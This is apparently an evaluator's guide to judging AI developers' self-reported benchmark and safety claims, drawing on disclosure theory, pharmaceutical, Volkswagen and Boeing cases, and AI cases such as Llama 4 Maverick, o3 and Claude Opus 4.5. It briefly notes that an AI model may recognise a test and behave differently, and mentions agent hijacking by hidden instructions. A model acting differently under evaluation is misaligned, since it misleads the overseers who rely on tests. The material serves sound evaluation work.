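Recent work treats this pattern as a benchmark. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes Dye's result that a sender who is more likely to have evidence discloses a wider range of it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) adds that, for a given disclosure threshold, silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed.

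Learning whether a test took place can therefore be nearly as useful as learning the score. In the example, an evaluator who finds out that a silent developer did run the test should cut the estimate from 33 to 17. An earlier system card that includes the test, or a staff member's remark about it, can be enough evidence that the developer ran it.

Developers can also publish only part of a result. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Gao (2022) studies a sender who holds a large set of genuine observations and can leave out any of them. She notes that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. The sender's best strategy is to drop observations until the rest look like the complete data of someone with better results.

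Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test conversations and its model misbehaves in 100 of them. If it drops 91 of the bad ones, it can publish 909 genuine conversations with a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Unless readers know that it ran 1,000, they can't tell that 91 are missing and will see an ordinary safe model. In Gao's model, this kind of omission also harms some honest senders. Those with good results or little data disclose everything but still meet suspicion, because others imitate them. A developer with good results therefore has a reason to prove how many tests it ran.

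### When nobody can check the statement

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, examine a sender who can say anything without penalty and whose claims nobody can check. They find that such a sender can convey only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. The closer the sender's interests are to the reader's, the more the reader can learn.

In the simplest version of their model, the truth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the developer wants readers to believe a figure 10 points above the truth, it can credibly report only "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above 30. Readers who hear "low" guess 15, and readers who hear "high" guess 65. When the truth is exactly 30, the developer wants readers to believe 40, which is halfway between those guesses, so it has no preference. Below 30 it prefers "low", and above 30 it prefers "high".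 Readers could not trust a more precise message such as "exactly 52", because the developer would also want to use it when the truth was 42.

Once the developer wants readers to be wrong by 25 points or more, even the two-word vocabulary conveys no information. A company that simply wants to look as safe as possible is in that position, so evaluators should give very little weight to an uncheckable assurance that it takes safety seriously. They should give more weight to an uncheckable warning that a test environment is broken, because the developer and the evaluator usually both want the test to work.

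*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models where senders can withhold facts but not lie, and models in the tradition of Sobel and Crawford, where senders can lie without penalty. AI developers' reports usually fall between the two. Outsiders may be unable to check a statement when it is made, but a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee may later expose it as false, and false statements can carry legal penalties.

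### How much the best of several runs inflates a score

Selection can inflate a score even when every run is genuine and the developer publishes the setup in full. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run by chance, with a standard error of 2.5 points. One run is as likely to be too high as too low. A developer that runs the test several times and publishes the best result will on average report too high a figure. If the runs are independent and the errors follow a normal distribution, the average inflation is:

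| Number of runs | Average inflation of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 6.3 points |

Each figure is 2.5 times the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and one publishes a single run while the other publishes the best of five. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the second developer reports the higher score five times in six.

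The correction is smaller when the runs share some of their error. If the questions happen to suit the model, every run on them benefits equally, so that luck doesn't widen the gap between the best run and the average. If half of the variance is common to every run, the inflation for five runs drops from 2.9 points to about 2.1. If the runs use different settings, as with GPT-6 Astra's six effort levels, some of the gap may be a real difference in performance.

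In the table, even picking the best of 100 runs adds only about 6 points, so it can't account for a 20-point lead. Choosing which tests to publish has no such limit. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the file drawer problem in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts his worst case, in which journals are filled with the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance. At that rate, a researcher who runs 20 tests for an effect that doesn't exist has a 64% chance of finding it at least once.

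### Antidepressant trials

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given the record in other industries. The best-known cases are a selected sample, since honest self-reporting seldom makes news. An evaluator can't use them to estimate how often companies mislead, but can learn from them how it happens and how it is discovered.

The medical evidence is unusually good because researchers could compare what companies told a regulator with what doctors read. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application, state their methods in advance, and later submit the results, including raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of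 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturers when they found none.

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found that 48 of 51 trials (94%) were positive. The FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so size does not explain why they went unpublished.

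The main mechanism was omission, but Turner and colleagues also found a subtler one in 11 articles that presented disappointing trials as successes. In all 11, the result that the company had named in advance as the main one was not significant. Nine left it out, and the other two placed it below a more favourable finding.

Estimates of the drugs' benefit show roughly how much each practice exaggerated it. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. In the FDA's data, the average was 0.31 for all trials and 0.37 for the published ones. The journal articles gave an average of 0.41. Unpublished trials therefore account for a little over half of the exaggeration, and how the articles presented results accounts for the rest.

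The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so selection exaggerated a real effect by about a third. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but readers of the published trials see an inflated effect in either case.

Statistical tests for selective reporting already existed, but Turner and colleagues knew of none that could reliably detect it or rule it out. The FDA's register worked because it listed the trials before anyone knew the results. This removed the uncertainty that lets Dye's managers stay silent, at least for people who could see the files. The researchers got the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act, and the reviews of the four newer ones from the FDA's website.

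### Volkswagen's emissions software

A complete set of genuine results can also mislead if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 model year 2009 to 2016 diesel vehicles in the US with software that turned the full emissions controls on only during testing. In normal driving, these vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's case summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

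Regulators had made the emissions test easy to recognise by standardising it. They run cars on rollers in a laboratory and follow a published speed profile, so that every manufacturer is treated the same and anyone can repeat the result. One American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that Volkswagen's software used conditions such as elapsed time and distance to infer that a test was under way. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, also lists steering wheel position, which can reveal a test because a car on rollers can travel for miles without anyone steering.

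Repeating the official test any number of times would not have revealed the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to study emissions from three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens. The researchers found that laboratory results did not match measurements on the road. In its announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, California's air regulator, CARB, credits this work with prompting the official investigation.

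Volkswagen's explanations were no help. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reports that the company first denied using such a device and admitted it only in September 2015. Automotive Fleet quotes the US Justice Department's allegation that employees followed a strategy "to disclose as little as possible" when regulators asked about the discrepancy. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to charges including obstruction of justice, which the Justice Department says was for destroying documents.

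The company also admitted more only as regulators found more. The EPA's September notice covered cars with 2.0-litre engines. In early November the agency accused Volkswagen of using a device in some 3.0-litre models from 2014 onwards. About two weeks later the company told the agency that all its US 3.0-litre diesels had contained one since 2009. An evaluator should therefore be wary of assuming that a confession made under pressure is complete.

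Contag and colleagues later showed that inspecting the software could also expose the device. They wrote a program that found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 versions of engine software. They relied on technical documents that had leaked to car enthusiasts, which regulators could have demanded from the manufacturer. They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X that worked on a timer.

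AI models raise a similar problem even if nobody writes deceptive code, because a model may recognise a test from its contents and act differently. Repeating a developer's published test can confirm the developer's figures, but a test the model is unlikely to recognise gives better evidence of how it behaves in use.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a check can fail when the checkers work for the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing paid the employees who did this work on its aircraft and managed their careers, but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

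The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

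In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The crashes exposed the problem by giving investigators flight data and the authority to demand internal documents.

The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so the case doesn't prove that company staff can never check their employer's product. They often understand it better than the regulator. But their approval deserves little extra weight if the company controls their pay and promotion and they can't safely report bad news to the regulator. Both conditions also matter for an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company on the company's terms.

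### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation also has a system in which people readily report their own errors. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

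The FAA started a scheme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting them. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received well over a million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

NASA has no power to punish the people who report to it, and it removes identifying details before it shares a report. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, provided the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot has a clean recent record.

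Under these rules, a pilot who has made a mistake is better off reporting it, which reverses the usual incentive. Staying silent is risky, because a co-pilot or controller may have seen the same event and report it. Pilots also have a stake in fixing the hazard, because they will fly the same routes again.

Even so, the reports show only that a hazard exists, and NASA warns against using them to estimate how common it is. Because people choose whether to write, a rise in reports about one airport may mean only that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

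A copy of this system would protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots. There are many thousands of airline crews but only a handful of frontier AI companies, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous incident report described. Individual employees are more like pilots. They see mistakes first-hand, and an independent body could conceal which of thousands of colleagues had made a report.

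## Checking the record of AI developers' own reports

Epoch AI has produced the nearest thing to a base rate for how often AI developers' own reports are wrong. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and compared its own score with the developer's published score.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
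|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. That is probably right for this test, but the method could miss an exaggeration of nearly 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 points for Claude Opus 4.1, because a difference has to be about twice the standard error to count as significant.

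One of the eight scores is also not a self-report. Mistral had published no GPQA result, so Epoch AI used an outside tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed. It happens to be the only published score well below Epoch AI's. Without it, the average difference for the other seven is

(1.2 + 1.7 − 0.2 + 2.8 + 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4) / 7 ≈ 1.1 points

and the standard error of that average is

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0 points

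The true average could therefore range from a 1-point understatement to a 3-point overstatement. Six of the seven differences favour the developer, which would happen about 6% of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. A small real overstatement seems more likely than not. It could come from publishing the better of two runs or from using prompts that suit the model.

The standard errors are also poorly suited to this comparison. They mostly reflect chance in which questions the benchmark contains, and much of that effect cancels out because the developers used the same questions. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, so its scores vary little from run to run. But the significance test doesn't account for noise in the developers' scores.

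The result also depends on which self-report Epoch AI chose. It used 74.9 for Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the later Claude Opus 4.5 lists Opus 4.1 at 81.0 with a large reasoning budget. With that figure, the difference would be 7.8 points, which is significant. The most likely explanation is that both lower scores came from runs with less reasoning, in which case the original comparison was fair.

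An evaluator can accept a developer's score on a simple public test after allowing perhaps 3 points for exaggeration. But the developers knew that anyone could rerun this test cheaply, so Epoch AI's comparison measures their accuracy where a false figure would be easiest to catch. Rerunning the test would not reveal that a model had memorised the answers, because the model would score just as well for Epoch AI. The comparison also covers only one model per developer, all released between 2023 and 2025.

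### Comparisons from 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from both American and Chinese companies. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and reproduced the GPQA Diamond score DeepSeek had reported (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it looked about eight months behind.

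CAISI repeated the exercise in July with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reproduced the company's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME, the mathematics competition. Z.ai had also claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Claude Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

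| Model | GPQA Diamond (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 78.0% |

This pattern could arise because models were trained on public questions or because the benchmark has become too easy to distinguish between strong models. In either case, an accurate GPQA score provides very little information about which model writes better code.

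CAISI is part of the US government, which might want Chinese models to appear less advanced, and outsiders cannot check a private test. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results, and it used the settings each developer recommended. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai supplies, so an evaluator who left out the prompt might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

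Z.ai published no results on cyberattacks, on safeguards or on resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions turn an agent against its user. CAISI's findings in these areas were mixed. GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit in ten test tasks, but no publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. Z.ai would surely have advertised that resistance if it had known about it, so at least some of the results are probably missing because Z.ai had not run the tests.

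Outside results tend to differ more from developers' own when a model has to act over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, Epoch AI measured 68% for GPT-5.1, while OpenAI had reported 76.3%. *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log, attributes the difference to the harness. Anthropic reports that it measured 61.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on FinanceAgent, a test of an entry-level financial analyst's work, while the benchmark's maker, Vals AI, measured 55.2% with the same settings. Two cases are too few to establish a base rate. Until there are more, it seems sensible to expect independent scores on such tests to be 5 to 10 points lower than the developer's, and not to treat the difference as dishonesty.

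Most scores have not been checked against another organisation's result. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. That count includes disagreements between outsiders, and the 5% threshold does not account for chance, so the result does not show that developers are wrong half the time.

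Developers also disclosed less than outsiders about how they ran their tests. For 180 pairings that both had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the tests, such as the limit on answer length. Outsiders gave only 16.6% of them.

A developer's scores for competing models need separate checking, because a developer can report its own model's score accurately and still misstate its lead. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reports describe rerunning the rival models under one set of conditions, and only eight include any test by a third party.

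### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta in second place. In its launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Meta credited the result to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

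LMArena then ranked the downloadable version 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests behind the original result. In these, the experimental version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) takes this as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the benchmark.

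Meta denied that it had trained on test questions. It explained its choice of which Llama 4 version to enter on LMArena by saying that it tries out many variants, a reply that heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls somewhat evasive. The article also notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tightened its rules.

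Selection also contributed to the high score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the top scorer would on average have landed about two standard errors above its true level by luck. The variants surely differed, so Meta probably also found one that voters preferred, but people who downloaded Maverick did not get that variant.

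Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview. LeCun's admission deserves less weight than a senior insider's normally would, because he had recently said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. His account is believable mainly because Meta's launch text and LMArena's second ranking already supported it.

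Meta's main error was reporting the score of a different version, and selection made it worse. Close readers of the launch text could see the word "experimental", so the concealment was not complete, but Meta did not tell readers that they could not have that version.

In Epoch AI's comparison, which includes the same model, Meta's GPQA score for Maverick was 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's. This was the largest excess in the table but well within the noise. A developer can be accurate about one test and misleading about another in the same announcement, so evaluators should judge each claim separately.

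### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve more than 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said on the livestream that the figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used an unusually large amount of computation on each problem.

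OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored higher, at 15 to 19%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing or different questions. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the December result covered 180 problems and Epoch AI's covered 290. The change of questions cannot explain the whole gap. If o3 solved 10% of 290 problems, it solved 29. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, its score on those would be

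29 / 180 ≈ 16%

which is still far below 25%. This assumes that the larger set contains the smaller one.

The released o3 was also a different model from the December version, which explains more of the discrepancy. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said that every released version was smaller. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed that the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use, and said that benchmark results might therefore differ. ARC Prize relabelled its old o3 scores as "preview". One of those scores, 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, had cost an estimated $34,400 per task to achieve.

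OpenAI's reported score of 25% was probably accurate for the model and amount of compute it used. It became misleading four months later, when OpenAI released a weaker model under the same name. An evaluator who had recorded the model version and compute in December would have known to wait for a new test. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score raised a similar problem with the harness.

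OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owns the problems, but its involvement was initially hidden. Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that it asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI shares the blame for this concealment, because its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company.

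According to The Decoder, OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. It had agreed only verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI had kept a separate set of problems for independent testing. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. If memorised answers had produced the 25%, the released o3 would probably have reproduced many of them too, so its score of 10% is mild evidence that OpenAI kept the agreement.

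Both scores also depended on a faulty answer key. Epoch AI audited the benchmark in 2026 and corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its four tiers, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. Independent testers also make mistakes, so when an outside score disagrees with a developer's, the outside score may be the wrong one.

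### What Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on

ARC-AGI-1 is an older set of puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few examples. It has public training questions, public test questions and a semi-private set. In the first version of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it had trained the model only on the public training questions. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, the day of the model's release, it said it had trained the model on a mix of the public training and test questions.

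The same correction replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions, some of which had turned out to be in the model's training data, with one of scores on the semi-private set. Anthropic adds that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set, but this can be true only of the corrected card.

The headline result of 80.0% still stands because ARC Prize measured it on semi-private questions, which Anthropic says it did not train on. The false statement about training still mattered, since anyone who relied on it would have read the public-test chart as a sign of how the model handles new puzzles.

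Outsiders would have struggled to discover the error, because a model that does much better on public test questions than on private ones may have trained on the public ones, or the public ones may just be easier. Anthropic does not say who noticed the mistake or how. Admitting it went mildly against the company's interest, since the error did not affect the score that ARC Prize had measured.

In the same card, Anthropic made a more damaging admission about AIME, on which Opus 4.5 scored 92.8% without tools. The company had tried to remove the competition's questions from its training data. Its filters dropped documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs and any document that shared more than 40% of its 20-token sequences with a test, but rephrased questions and worked solutions got through.

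For example, in one answer the model made an error and reached the fraction 27,903/32,768. The last step was to add the numerator and denominator, which gives 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the original problem. Anthropic published the score with a warning that contamination may have inflated it, but a reader who copies only the number into a table will lose that warning.

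### Staff estimates of AI speed-up

A developer's staff can also make false reports that they sincerely believe. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers described each task and predicted how long it would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal probability.

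They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but they were clearly wrong to think AI had saved them time. Outside experts were no more accurate: economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

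The working times that the programmers recorded contradicted their own impressions. The programmers also had no product to sell. An AI company's staff use their employer's model every day and may own shares in the company, so they have at least as much reason to overrate the model.

Evaluators can turn this result into a rough correction. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers thought they needed 80 minutes with it but needed 119. They believed they were 1.25 times as fast when they were 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce a staff estimate of 2 times to about 1.3.

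Evaluators should not apply that factor mechanically, because the trial tested early 2025 tools on mature projects with strict standards, and the programmers had only moderate experience with AI. The slowdown result is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

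Even these figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up. The first trial still shows that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed, even whether it speeds them up or slows them down. Nobody has measured how large this error is with the tools of late 2026.

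It helps to ask workers how much AI increases the value of their work, not only how much it speeds them up. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median reported speedup was 3 times, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand, even though it isn't worth days of work.

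The respondents came mostly from GitHub, academic directories and METR's contacts, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey cannot represent the industry. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they adjusted their answers because they knew about the earlier trial. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

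Developers sometimes rely on staff estimates in safety decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds that Anthropic used to rule out a dangerous level of ability in AI research, so the company also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None thought it could fully replace a junior remote researcher. If heavy users tend to overrate AI, a unanimous "no" is more convincing than a "yes" would have been. But the sample was small, and all 18 worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

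When a company claims that its research has sped up, an evaluator should ask for timed work or a count of finished projects. If the company has only a poll of its staff, the evaluator can take it as evidence that they find the tools useful and give the claimed multiplier very little weight.

### Types of error and how developers handle them

These cases involve six types of error, each with different warning signs.

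| Type of error | How it shows itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Outsiders reproduce the published scores, but the model does worse on tests the developer did not choose | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Different version | The score falls when outsiders test the released model | Llama 4 Maverick, o3 |
| Test data in training | The model does much better on public questions than on new ones, or gives right answers after wrong working | Claude Opus 4.5 on AIME |
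| Miscounting | Figures do not add up, a chart contradicts the text, or mistakes go in both directions | The first ARC-AGI-1 chart for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Sincere misjudgement | People's impressions disagree with timed or counted results | METR's programmers |
| Concealment | An important fact emerges late, or only after someone gives permission | OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath |

The examples can't show how common each type of error is, because outsiders mostly catch errors in claims they can test. Most known cases therefore involve scores, while mistakes about training or incidents may go unnoticed for years.

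Evaluators should respond differently to each type. Nearly every developer chooses which results to publish, which is a reason to discount headline comparisons in general. If a developer reports a different version's score, that is a reason to check its version labels. Concealment should reduce trust more widely, because an evaluator who learns that a developer has hidden one relevant fact can no longer assume its other reports are complete.

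A developer's response to an error matters as much as the error itself. Anthropic's changelog gives the date, the false statement and its correction, so readers who relied on the old version can see what to revise. By contrast, Forlini had to compare archived copies of OpenAI's page to trace changes to the hallucination rate reported for GPT-6 Astra. In the Llama case, LMArena released the evidence and changed the rules, while Meta defended its practice. If LeCun is right, Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole generative AI group, which at least suggests that Meta's leadership took the matter seriously.

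Evaluators should not trust a developer less simply because it publishes many corrections. Suppose two developers each make 20 errors a year, and one corrects 15 while the other corrects 3. The first developer's reports are left with 5 errors and the second's with 17, yet an evaluator who counted corrections would think the first was five times as careless. Penalizing the first developer for its corrections would also give both a reason to correct fewer errors.

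A correction deserves credit if the developer found the error itself, if admitting it was against the developer's interests, and if the same error doesn't recur. Repeated errors of the same type should lower trust in that type of claim, even if the developer apologises for them. If a developer's mistakes nearly always make its models look better, carelessness is a poor explanation, because careless mistakes should go in both directions.

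## Testing a claim from outside with ordinary access

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 followed a sequence that an evaluator with only a public interface can copy. The evaluator reproduces the developer's settings, runs the developer's own test, and then tests the same skill with a private test the developer has not seen. The private test comes last because a low score on it means little until the evaluator has shown that the model is running properly.

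### The re-run procedure

The evaluator takes the test settings from the restated claim. For GLM-5.2, CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations and ran the model at reduced numerical precision, because Z.ai seemed to do the same for its own customers. Reproducing Z.ai's published scores helped confirm that the lower precision had not worsened the model's performance. CAISI could choose the precision because Z.ai publishes the model's parameters. With a closed model, the evaluator has to use what the interface provides, and should record the provider's name with the other test conditions.

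The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar check in its *Best Practice*. The network, a group of government institutes from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, advises evaluators to run a small trial first, compare the result with the developer's score and investigate any large discrepancy. Such a discrepancy may mean that a provider is serving the model badly.

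An evaluator who follows this advice may keep adjusting the prompt until the score matches the developer's, but that shows only that the score is reachable. CAISI avoided this problem by checking its setup on one set of tests and drawing its main conclusions from others. The guide recommends tuning the settings on 70 to 80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, that leaves at most 59 questions, enough to detect only a large gap. It is better to fix the settings before the run.

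Evaluators can't re-run some scores. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a benchmark whose contents it has not described. To check such a claim, evaluators have to go straight to their own private test.

A private test needs tasks that have never been online, and the evaluator should run several other models on it too. The private test may be harder than the public one, so a lower score shows nothing on its own. The evaluator needs to know whether the model scores lower than others with similar public scores.

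When the gap between two models differs on public and private tests, the cause can be unclear. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 5.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, the public set of coding problems, and by 36.3 points on PortBench, its private coding test. GLM-5.2 may have learned the public answers, but the two tests probably also measure partly different skills, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.1 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the public test and 17.3 points lower on the private one. An evaluator should try a second private test before attributing the difference to leaked questions.

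### How many answers a test needs

Before deciding that two scores disagree, the evaluator needs to know how far they could differ by chance. For one run of GPQA Diamond at 85%, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. A model whose true rate is 85% will therefore often score anywhere from 80% to 90%.

Suppose a developer claims 85% and the evaluator wants to know whether the true figure is 3 points lower. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of answers needed is

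(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 1,100

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. This treats the developer's figure as exact. If it came from an independent sample of the same size, each side would need about 2,200 answers.

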